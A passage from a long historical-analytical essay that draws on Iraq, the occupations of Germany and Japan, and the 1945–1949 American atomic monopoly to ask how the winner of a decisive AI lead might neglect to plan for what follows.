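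He also points to the damage the neglect caused, but this argument is weaker because a reasonable gamble can turn out badly. His strongest evidence is that officials received specific warnings and still had no fallback. Uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for several outcomes, and Feith's defence would be more convincing if the Pentagon had done so.

Some preparation would also have been cheap. Suppose planners in 2002 had seen a 10% chance of an insurgency costing $300 billion, and thought a better plan would cut that cost by a tenth. The plan would have been worth $3 billion on average, or 12 times the cost of Millennium Challenge. These odds and savings are invented. Some preparations would also have cost far more than a war game, such as sending an extra 240,000 troops. But the example suggests that Peterson's fool had a point, at least about preparations that took few resources from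 the fighting.

### How far the pattern holds

Tierney relies mainly on Iraq, Afghanistan and Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, all of which ended badly. A list of failures can't show how often leaders neglect the aftermath, because it leaves out those who planned well and those who planned badly but got lucky. Rose's list is better, because he includes wars whatever their outcome. He also drafted his argument as a dissertation long before 2003, so he didn't invent it to explain Iraq.

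Even so, some of Rose's cases count against a simple version of his claim. He praises the containment of North Korea after 1953 as carefully thought out and durable. The occupations of Germany and Japan, which American officials planned during the war, are a larger exception. At Rose's Carnegie Council talk, an audience member objected that Chinese and Soviet power had stopped the United States in Korea, and that it had simply lost in Vietnam. Rose replied that American leaders could have kept fighting but chose not to make the sacrifices required. Both may be right, but a better plan for the aftermath would not have made those sacrifices much smaller.

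The Iraq warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Officials also heard that Saddam might use chemical weapons, burn the oil fields and drive more than a million people from their homes, and they prepared for these dangers. A later review by a former senior CIA official found that the agency had been largely right about Iraq's ethnic and tribal politics but wrong about its weapons. Policymakers relied on the weapons judgments and ignored the political ones, but they couldn't have known in advance which would prove right. *After Saddam* calls the government's optimistic assumptions "not unreasonable" and blames officials for failing to challenge them, which is a fairer criticism than blaming them for guessing wrong.

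Acting on the warnings might not have saved the occupation either. Thomas Blanton, whose archive published the Desert Crossing papers, concluded that Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 American troops (CBS News, *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*). If he was right, the war game would have been most useful as an argument against invading.

The evidence also comes mostly from the United States, and some of the proposed causes may be peculiar to it. Psychologists cited by Tierney consider Americans unusually optimistic, and few other countries have had as much opportunity to develop a dislike of nation-building. Still, other countries have had the same problem. A British parliamentary committee found some evidence that neither British nor American planning for Iraq had covered the full range of predictions. In 1941, Japanese leaders debated the best date for attacking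 Pearl Harbor but barely considered how the war would end, hoping that Americans would tire of it. But Japan was the weaker side, so its leaders were gambling on survival more than neglecting to plan for what would follow a victory.

Libya is a closer parallel. In 2011, a NATO air campaign that Britain and France had pressed for helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the country later fell into civil war. President Barack Obama said in 2016 that failing to plan for the aftermath was probably his worst mistake. A British parliamentary committee criticised David Cameron's government for much the same reason. Both leaders knew what had happened in Iraq. They seem to have learned to avoid an occupation but not to prepare for a government's collapse, which is roughly what Tierney's account of aversion would predict.

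### Planning backwards

Tierney proposes that planners begin with the end of the war. They would describe the outcome they want in detail, including the country's political system, its economy and the date by which all this should be in place. They would then work out what has to happen just before that, and so on back to the present. Game theorists use a similar method, called backward induction, in which they choose a first move by working out the best last move and reasoning back from it.

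For Iraq, planners might have started with the goal of a stable, reasonably democratic ally in 2006 and worked backward. That goal would have required national elections in 2005, which would have required security forces able to protect voters. The planners would then have had to say who would train those forces and who would keep order in the meantime. Planners who begin with the invasion can leave these questions until later. Tierney thinks the government should reconsider the war if planners can't find a believable route from the goal back to the present.

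Rose makes the simpler recommendation of numbering the phases of a war in reverse, so that planning becomes a countdown to the settlement. American planners called the aftermath Phase IV, and he jokes that nobody ever gets to the fourth item on a to-do list. *After Saddam* favors abolishing the phases, because they encourage planners to treat the aftermath as a separate job. Feith himself later said officials had made a "major error" in expecting reconstruction to start only after the war.

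Tierney doesn't offer a case in which planning backwards worked, and he admits that overconfident people might simply imagine an easy route. He therefore recommends also planning forwards, perhaps with separate teams whose results the government would compare. He also suggests appointing an official to criticise the plan, but worries that leaders would treat a single appointed critic as a formality. A committee whose job was to get the plan rejected would be harder to ignore.

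None of these methods would have protected the Interim Authority, which officials had agreed on before the war and Bush dropped over lunch. A plan also needs a rule about who can change it and whom they must consult first. Such a rule would have required Bush to hear from Powell before he made the change. It should still allow changes, since conditions in Baghdad had changed by May.

### Could an AI winner make the same mistakes?

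None of this research is about AI, so applying it to AI companies or governments requires inference. The division of labour seems the cause most likely to apply. An AI company has many people building the next model and probably far fewer planning what to do if that model gives the company a decisive lead. Moving engineers or computing power to this planning would slow work on the model. A manager who proposed the move during a close race would be in much the same position as Peterson.

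Distance in time could matter too. While a decisive lead seems years away, executives may judge their plans for it by how attractive the goals are. A promise to share the benefits of AI with all of humanity is easy to agree with, and few people will ask which office would make the payments. The theory also suggests making the distant event more concrete. For example, a company could rehearse the first week after discovering that its model was two years ahead, to check whether staff know whom to contact.

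The change of mindset after a decision is another risk, though the evidence for it in Iraq is weaker. A company or government that has committed to winning may treat doubts about the aftermath as doubts about the race. If so, the best time to plan is before that commitment, which some companies and governments have already made.

The aversion to nation-building probably doesn't carry over directly, but AI developers may have their own version of it. Many would say that governing is a job for elected officials, and they may well be right. But Franks also thought the aftermath was someone else's job, and leaving it to elected officials is safe only if they know the job is theirs and are preparing for it.

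Overconfidence might be harder to spot in AI, because many developers worry openly about catastrophe. American officials also worried about catastrophe in Iraq, but they prepared carefully for a wave of refugees and assumed the rest would be fairly easy if it didn't come. An AI company could make a similar mistake by preparing in detail for a model that disobeys its makers but hardly at all for one that obeys them.

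## Whether planning changes the outcome: Germany, Japan and the record of occupations

The United States began planning for the aftermath of the Second World War long before the war ended. In May 1942, three years before Germany surrendered, the Army opened a school to train officers to govern enemy territory. The occupations of Germany and Japan turned two enemies into democratic allies, so victors don't always neglect the aftermath. It is harder to show that the planning caused the success, because American planners were wrong about a lot and both countries had advantages that didn't come from the planning.

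### Training people to govern

According to Patterson (2011), in *Revisiting a School of Military Government*, the US Army had governed occupied territory in every war since the War of 1812 but had always treated the job as an afterthought. Colonel Irwin Hunt, who reported on the American occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War, complained that no Army school taught a course on it. Carafano, Dillon and Roberts (2005), in *Winning the Peace*, call this a "tradition of forgetting". The Army's 1923 regulations, meant to record the lessons of the war, left out the Rhineland. Hunt's report eventually helped produce a field manual on military government in 1940, according to a study from the think tank CSIS.

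The new school, in Charlottesville, Virginia, took about 100 officers at a time. Its first students came from local government, law firms, police forces and public health departments. They studied the law of occupation, the methods Americans, Germans and Japanese had used in earlier occupations, and some public administration. They then studied the countries they might have to govern, mainly Germany, Italy and Japan.

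The Army soon realised it would need far more graduates. In the Rhineland it had used 213 officers to govern about a million people. The school could train 450 officers a year, enough at that ratio to govern about two million. In September 1942, planners estimated that they needed 6,000 trained officers worldwide and another 6,000 from combat units. Ten universities set up courses, and in the last four months of 1943 the whole programme produced more than 2,000 graduates.

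In the Army's official history, *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946*, Ziemke (1975) calls the earliest of these steps "in some ways more significant" than the later plans for Germany. The Army had decided, somewhat reluctantly, that it needed a doctrine and trained people before it had any territory to govern.

The reluctance persisted. When President Roosevelt wanted to free more ships to take military government staff to Europe, the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that the best way to prepare for the postwar period "is to end the war quickly", as Carafano and colleagues report. Commanders preparing to invade Iraq in 2003 thought much the same. The attitude probably did less harm in the 1940s because the school was already producing graduates.

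### The fight over Germany's future

In the summer of 1944, a team of mostly graduates of the Army's training programme wrote a handbook for governing Germany. It proposed reviving German industry fairly quickly. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, was outraged and complained to Roosevelt, who also criticised the handbook.

Morgenthau wanted to strip Germany of its heavy industry so that it could never fight another war. A Treasury memorandum of September 1944, quoted by HistoryNet, said the Army should control the German economy solely "to facilitate military operations and military occupation". That month, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a statement in favour of making Germany a mainly agricultural country. The reaction was bad when newspapers found out about the plan, and Roosevelt backed away within weeks without choosing another. *Program for Germany*, a chapter of an official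 history of Eisenhower's headquarters, says the Allied governments were slow to reach conclusions about Germany throughout the war.

The order that eventually emerged was the *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* of April 1945, usually called JCS 1067 and reproduced in the collection German History in Documents and Images. It required the Army to treat Germany as an enemy state, forbid its soldiers to fraternise with Germans, and exclude Nazis from public life and senior jobs in business. It allowed German factories to produce enough to supply the occupying troops and provide the population with a basic livelihood, but living standards in the American zone were not to rise above those in neighbouring countries.

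JCS 1067 had a loophole that allowed whatever production was necessary to prevent starvation, or "disease and unrest" that would endanger the occupying troops. General Lucius Clay, who ran the military government, could use it to justify a good deal of economic repair. Many of his staff had taught or studied at the military government schools, and Patterson says the rejected handbook became the unofficial policy of the American zone.

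Patterson wants the Army to revive the school, so she has a reason to stress its influence. Whatever Clay's staff believed, they did not produce a quick recovery. Secretary of State George Marshall still feared an economic collapse in Germany in the winter of 1947. In July 1947, Washington replaced JCS 1067 with a directive based on the opposite idea, that Europe needed a productive Germany. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) attributes the reversal mainly to the Cold War. The cost of feeding Germans who couldn't earn a living must also have contributed.

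The practical plans for Germany had problems too. Planners expected to take over a zone with working local governments, but HistoryNet reports that these had collapsed as the Allies advanced. The Army also had to look after three million hungry slave labourers in its zone, far more than its relief organisations could handle. American intelligence had predicted a guerrilla army of about 40,000 Nazis, but it never appeared. Tank and artillery units had to work as police without suitable training or equipment until the Army began fielding a dedicated constabulary months later.

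### Japan: a plan to rule indirectly and a constitution written in a week

Planning for Japan also started in 1942, when a small group of State Department specialists began studying what to do after victory. From December 1944, a committee of the State, War and Navy departments (SWNCC) had the job of turning such studies into a single policy. The departments could settle their disputes there before orders went out.

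Planners first expected American officers to govern Japan directly. The Army was training officers for this, and in September 1944 The Harvard Crimson's *Carl J. Friedrich Heads New Unit* reported that about 80 had arrived from Charlottesville to study the languages and governments of the Far East. Japan surrendered in August 1945, earlier than most planners had expected and with its government intact. Washington revised its policy and told General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander, to work through the Japanese government, including the emperor, as long as it did what he wanted.

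MacArthur's headquarters had prepared proclamations imposing direct military rule on Japan, but withdrew them on September 3, 1945, after Japan's foreign minister protested. Japanese ministries therefore carried out most of the occupation's orders. The Americans needed fewer troops and administrators as a result, but they also depended on officials who had served the wartime government.

The planners never settled what to do with the emperor. SWNCC 228, the committee's policy on reforming the Japanese government, reached MacArthur in January 1946. It said the Japanese should either abolish the imperial institution or make it democratic. Later that month, MacArthur warned Washington that putting the emperor on trial might require a million troops for an indefinite period. He wanted to keep the emperor, so this wasn't a neutral estimate, but officials in Washington did not want to test it.

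SWNCC 228 also listed what a new constitution should contain, including a government answerable to voters, a legislature with control of the budget, and guaranteed civil rights. It advised MacArthur to order reforms only as a last resort, because the Japanese would be less likely to accept and keep them if they knew foreigners had imposed them.

MacArthur soon did roughly what the document advised against. In early February, a newspaper published a Japanese government committee's cautious draft constitution, which left most of the emperor's powers in place. MacArthur told his own staff to write a better one. They wrote it in about a week, partly because an international commission with a say over the constitution was about to start work. The group of about two dozen Americans included Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo and wrote much of the section on women's rights. Japanese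 officials then negotiated changes, including a second chamber of parliament, and the constitution took effect in May 1947.

Japan went more than seventy years without amending its postwar constitution. The planners therefore seem to have been wrong to fear that Japanese people would reject an imposed constitution, or at least one that kept the emperor and that Japan's own parliament debated and passed. The drafters also had an earlier planning document, SWNCC 228, to work from.

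| | Planned in advance and kept | Planned, then dropped | Largely improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Trained military government officers; the removal of Nazis from power, though less thoroughly than intended | Tight limits on industry; the ban on fraternising; reliance on existing local governments | Relief on a far larger scale than expected; new local governments; a police-style constabulary |
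| Japan | Disarmament; the main aims of political reform | Direct military rule; leaving the constitution to the Japanese | The text of the constitution; the decision not to try the emperor |

### Troops, money and time

In 2003, just as the occupation of Iraq was beginning, RAND published the best-known attempt to explain why these occupations went so well. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003) compares Germany and Japan with Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. It defines success as leaving behind lasting democratic institutions, and measures the soldiers, police, aid and time each occupation used.

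Dobbins and colleagues conclude that the most important factor under the occupier's control is the level of effort. Per inhabitant, Kosovo received 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops as Afghanistan, and by 2003 it had made more progress towards democracy. No American soldiers died in post-conflict combat in Germany, Japan, Bosnia or Kosovo, while 43 died in Somalia and 30 had died in Afghanistan by the time of the study. The researchers infer that a larger force faces less resistance. They say a lasting transition takes at least five years.

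Japan fits this account badly. It received $4.1 billion in aid in its first two years, compared with Germany's $11.6 billion (both in 2001 dollars). Per person, that was less than Haiti received and about as much as Afghanistan did. The occupying force was also smaller, relative to population, than those in Germany, Bosnia and Kosovo. Dobbins and colleagues explain that Japan's existing authorities cooperated and that its people were exhausted after firebombing and two nuclear attacks. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that cooperation and total defeat can make up for a lack of troops and money, so effort alone doesn't explain how occupations turn out.

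Japan's basic political reforms were in place by 1947, before prosperity returned. Japanese incomes in 1945 were half their 1939 level and did not pass the prewar level until 1956. Growth seems to have helped people accept the new system more than it helped create it.

Seven cases are also very few, and the choice of cases affects the answer. The study leaves out Vietnam on the grounds that American political aims there were more limited, but the United States spent enormous effort there and still failed. It also sent far more troops and money to Afghanistan after 2003 than before, and stayed until 2021, when the Taliban returned to power. A defender of the RAND view could say that this effort came too late and was still too small for a country of that size. Dobbins and colleagues had also warned that staying long doesn't guarantee success. Still, the outcome in Afghanistan makes it harder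 to believe that effort was the main thing missing in 2003.

Dobbins and colleagues note that the occupations of Germany and Japan both began with very short timetables, which the United States later extended. If long occupations were essential to success, the original plans were wrong about one of the things that mattered most, which makes it harder to credit the planners with the outcome.

### Other occupations

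Edelstein criticizes the RAND study for recommending a long commitment without examining why some occupiers stay and some populations let them. He looked at 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that more failed than succeeded. Unlike RAND, he counts an occupation as a success if it secures the occupier's interests at a reasonable cost and leaves behind a country that won't cause trouble, whether or not it is a democracy.

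He argues that occupations usually need a long time to succeed, but that long occupations provoke nationalist resistance and make voters at home impatient. Time alone isn't enough, since the American occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic in the early twentieth century were long and failed anyway. He thinks success becomes possible when the population sees that it needs help, when both sides fear the same outside enemy, and when the occupier can credibly promise to leave.

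The Germans and Japanese had ruined cities to rebuild and shared the Americans' fear of the Soviet Union. Edelstein thinks people who compare Iraq with Germany and Japan usually underrate this fear. It gave the United States a reason to keep paying for the occupations and gave the occupied countries a reason to tolerate them.

But the Soviet threat seems to have played a narrower role, because much of the early cooperation, including Japan's new constitution, came before the Cold War had fully taken shape. The threat better explains why the United States rebuilt German industry and stayed for years than why so few people resisted in 1945. Exhaustion and total defeat seem to have mattered more for the lack of resistance.

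Edelstein excludes Soviet control of Eastern Europe after 1945 from his cases because it is hard to say when it ended before 1989. This is sensible in a study of temporary occupations, but it removes a victor powerful enough to stay without much consent. The holder of a decisive AI lead might be more like that victor than like the United States in Japan.

In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes studied a broader group of cases, in which one state replaces another's government, whether or not it then occupies the country. He counted 120 between 1816 and 2008, according to a review by the political scientist James Lee Ray. Downes found that such regime changes make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and don't reduce the chance of conflict between the two states.

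The results are worst when the intervener changes the leader and little else. The new leader has to please both a foreign sponsor and the people at home, who often want different things. *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders* (Downes, 2021) finds that such leaders are more likely to be removed by force, particularly if the intervener has neglected the institutions a government needs. Germany and Japan got new institutions as well as new leaders.

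Ray thinks Downes should have been more selective about which other factors he controlled for. Suppose a foreign intervention makes a country poorer, and the poverty leads to civil war. A statistical analysis that compares only equally poor countries would miss part of the damage the intervention did. But if interventions tend to happen in countries that are already poor, an analysis that ignores poverty might attribute wars to them that would have happened anyway. The dispute affects the size of Downes's estimates more than the lesson for planners, which is that installing a friendly leader doesn't replace a plan for governing the country.

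### Did planning cause the success?

The occupations of Germany and Japan both involved planning, resources, existing institutions and the Soviet threat, so those two cases can't show which factor mattered most. Two other occupations provide a little more evidence.

The first is South Korea, which American troops occupied in September 1945. Patterson lists it among the places where graduates of the military government school served. But Washington had given Korea much less thought than Japan. After 35 years as a Japanese colony, Korea also had no national government of its own for the Americans to work through. Carafano and colleagues say South Korea took almost 50 years to become a full democracy with a free market. The school's training clearly wasn't enough by itself, though Korea also went through partition and war.

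The other comparison is the Rhineland, which Allied troops occupied in 1918, when Germany was already an industrial country with an experienced civil service. The troops left by 1930, and German forces marched back in in 1936. Industry and competent officials therefore don't ensure that an occupation works. The Rhineland occupation had modest aims and very little preparation, but it also followed a less complete defeat, and no common enemy later brought the two sides together.

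Total defeat, capable institutions and the Soviet threat probably explain more of the success in Germany and Japan than planning does. Planners could do nothing about the defeat or the institutions, and almost none of them in 1942 were counting on the Soviet threat. Both countries did well even though the United States dropped or reversed important parts of its plans.

But some of these explanations depend on each other. Japan's ministries helped the occupation because Washington decided to work through them and MacArthur withdrew the proclamations that would have pushed them aside. In Iraq, American officials had agreed to keep the army but then dissolved it. Good planning makes an occupier less likely to waste a country's existing institutions, so it may have mattered quite a lot in Japan. This argument is harder to make for Germany, where the local governments had collapsed and the main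 economic directive probably slowed recovery.

### What survives of a plan

The detailed instructions did worst. JCS 1067 lasted about two years, direct military rule in Japan lasted a day at most, and the manuals for Germany described governments that no longer existed. The trained people were more useful because they could act sensibly when the instructions turned out to be wrong. A graduate who knew how to restart a water system or appoint a temporary mayor could do so even if the handbook had not predicted that the town council would collapse.

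That capacity disappears if nobody maintains it. After the war, the Army closed the school and moved most of its civil affairs specialists into the reserves. Patterson blames the Army's new focus on deterrence, pressure to cut its numbers, and a long-standing dislike of military government among soldiers and civilians. When the Army again needed such specialists in large numbers, it had to start over.

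Clear authority also helped. MacArthur could abandon one policy and order a constitution within days because everyone in Tokyo knew he was in charge. The four powers occupying Germany had to agree unanimously on anything that affected the whole country, and often couldn't. But MacArthur's authority also let one unelected foreign general decide how Japan would be governed, and although he made some good decisions, a worse general would have had the same power.

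The ability to revise the plan may have been the most valuable part of the planning, and it is also the hardest to copy safely. The United States replaced a punitive policy in Germany with a generous one and stayed longer than it had intended. But Edelstein's third condition is a credible promise to the occupied population that the occupier will leave, and a victor free to change any policy could also break that promise. One answer is to fix a few commitments, such as the return of self-government, and leave the methods open.

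The United States had a selfish reason to treat occupied Germany and Japan generously, because it wanted both countries on its side against the Soviet Union. The holder of a decisive AI lead would lack this reason because it would have no comparable rival.

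## What the United States did with its atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly is probably the closest any country has come to having no comparable rival. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen complains that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, should have asked what came next once they knew that Germany and Japan were not close to having one. Several people connected with the project did ask, some of them well before the first test.

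### Warnings before the bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI, notes that Bohr didn't explain how control would work. According to Convergence Analysis, Roosevelt was interested at first but deferred to Churchill, who was opposed. In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the secretary of war that another country could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the basic science and setting up international inspections.

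Bohr's proposal would have given away less than it seemed to, because Soviet spies already knew about the project. No one knows whether Stalin would have negotiated seriously in 1944.

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory gave a fuller warning in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They considered several ways for America to protect itself by staying ahead and rejected them all. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, since physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. America couldn't monopolize the world's uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. It could build more and bigger bombs than anyone else, but a rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The scientists thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten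 to draw level.

They recommended demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it on Japan. They thought that if America used the bomb in a surprise attack, few countries would trust its wish to abolish the weapon. They also argued that if international control was hopeless and a race was inevitable, America should put off even a demonstration, because rivals would start late and half-heartedly while they were unsure that a bomb could work.

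The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, got different advice from its own scientists. On June 16 its Scientific Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and asking how they could cooperate. But the panel accepted a duty to use the bomb to save American lives, and it couldn't suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. On June 21 the committee reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. In July, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. In August, the month America bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The timing fits the scientists' prediction, though Stalin already had a smaller programme and might have expanded it anyway.

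### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada committed to seeking international control of atomic energy, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work on it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired an American committee that asked five consultants for ideas. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In under eight weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They began by rejecting the obvious solution, a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors.

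They objected that making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists. Each government would also worry that others were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

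The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or lease the world's uranium, run all the dangerous plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. An inspector who found a uranium mine that didn't belong to the Authority would know that something was wrong without having to judge anyone's motives.

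The consultants acknowledged that the Authority couldn't have defended its plants against the country they stood in. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and similar plants of their own, so they could arm themselves in time. This was a clever way to enforce a deal against a powerful member because it relied on a balance of capabilities rather than a court or police force.

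The consultants had much less to say about how to move to this scheme. The Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of uranium. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages, but negotiators would set most of the timetable, including the date when America stopped making bombs. The consultants thought the timetable would affect whether countries accepted the scheme but not whether it worked. They also reassured American readers that the United States would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway, but the Soviet government could read this too and had no reason to find it reassuring.

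### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on June 14, Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the rules. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

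He also proposed an order of events that favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with more room for private mining | National governments |
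| When America gives up its bombs | At a late stage, on a date to be negotiated | Once controls and punishments are in effect | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who responds to cheating | Other countries, alone or together | The UN, with no veto | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto |

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's approval. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

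### Why the Soviet Union refused

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under the American plan, foreign surveyors would map Soviet uranium while American factories went on making bombs. The survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow's only two cards were America's ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet uranium reserves. He said Washington wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Under the Soviet plan, America would have destroyed its bombs with little assurance that nobody was secretly building new ones.

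Baruch made the offer less attractive, but this problem predated him. The consultants had also put the uranium survey first and the bombs last.

Soviet officials didn't trust the proposed Authority either. The United States and its allies had a majority in the UN, and a physicist advising the Soviet delegation expected any such body to be American in practice. An arrangement can spread votes and plants fairly widely and still lack legitimacy in the country whose consent matters most.

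Stalin probably didn't want an agreement on any terms. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after Americans criticized Soviet proposals for lacking any. Holloway cautions that this doesn't mean Stalin thought a deal was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had lost hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda.

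The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than one sufficient cause. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have solved this, and suggest that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. They seem right about the outcome, but a fairer timetable might still have been worth offering, because refusing it would have done more damage to Stalin's standing in world opinion.

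### A small arsenal and an open question

While the UN talks went on, Congress settled who would control the bomb inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, gave ownership of all bomb material to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The act also cut Britain off from American atomic secrets, despite their wartime partnership, and Britain built its own bomb by 1952. Many scientists put more effort into fighting for civilian control than into the plan for international control.

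The commission inherited very little when it took over in 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at 13 bombs at the end of that year and 50 in 1948, and the military had trouble assembling and delivering them. One risk of negotiating with the Soviet Union was that it might learn how few bombs there were.

By 1948 the government still hadn't decided what the bombs were for. In September, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, officials considered whether to decide this in advance. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, usually called NSC-30, concluded that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons, that the president would decide whether to use them, and that nobody should decide yet whether, when or in what circumstances to do so.

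The council's staff argued that nobody could foresee the next war, so "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". They didn't want to confront the American public with a moral question before an emergency. They also assumed that any official discussion would reach Moscow, where a hint of hesitation might encourage an attack, and that it would frighten Western Europeans who relied on the bomb for protection. They had reason to worry about leaks, given how much Soviet spies had learned about the Manhattan Project. The risk of leaks is a serious difficulty for anyone who suggests that a government can avoid alarming others by planning in private.

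But leaving the question open favored using the bomb. NSC-30 expected military planners to use every weapon they had, so their plans would assume atomic attacks whether or not a president had approved the idea. A crisis would also bring pressure to use the bomb. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, predicted that voters might force a reluctant president to use it if they thought it would save American lives.

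NSC-30 clearly answered only one of the six aftermath questions, that of who decides. It also tied American self-restraint to progress on international control, which in effect answers when exceptional power ends, but the UN commission had already reported that further talks would be useless. NSC-30 didn't say what the United States would do with the Soviet Union if an atomic attack succeeded.

### The case for preventive war

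Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. Soon after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested that America could insist on disarming every country that wouldn't join it in a close alliance. He thought this might take one or two short wars. Generals including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States.

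They reasoned that war was likely sooner or later, and that it would be far worse once both sides had atomic weapons. If war was likely, the second point is hard to deny. Albert Einstein's reply, quoted by Convergence Analysis, was mostly about the aftermath. He noted that no military leader expected the Soviet Union to surrender without a huge land invasion. Even a victorious America would then have to rebuild a ruined Western Europe and police the Soviet Union for generations.

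The military's own study later supported him. In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. Its *Harmon Report* (1949) concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate, and that it would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight.

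Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons America never attacked the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. The Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe for a year or more. American planners had few bombs and didn't know where many of the targets were. Some officials also thought striking first was morally wrong, and Gentile observes that this ideal was strong enough to make supporters of preventive war speak cryptically.

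The most surprising reason is overconfidence. Officials who believed the monopoly would last many more years saw no need for a terrible war to preserve it. The same belief weakened support for international control, since most policymakers expected to stay ahead in any arms race over the next decade.

### The monopoly ends early

One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that the contrast between Soviet and American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He also thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the technology to use low-grade ore quickly. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

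The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and seven years before the war planners' date. The Franck group's estimate of three or four years was about right. The consultants of 1946 had predicted more vaguely that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

Groves had considered what Soviet industry could invent and build, but paid too little attention to what it could copy. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed information to Moscow. Groves had also supported publishing an official account of how America made the bomb because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

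America responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. By 1959, the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear bombs between them. The UN commission dissolved in 1952. Five years later, a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, began enforcing what Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) calls "partial measures" against the spread of the bomb.

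### Failure to plan, or a plan nobody would accept?

Seven months after Hiroshima, the United States had a detailed plan for giving up its atomic monopoly, far more specific than anything officials prepared for governing Iraq. The plan failed mainly because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept it, and probably wouldn't have accepted any plan that Congress could have accepted. The consultants had worked out the final arrangement carefully but left the dangerous transition years to the negotiators, although those years mattered most to Moscow.

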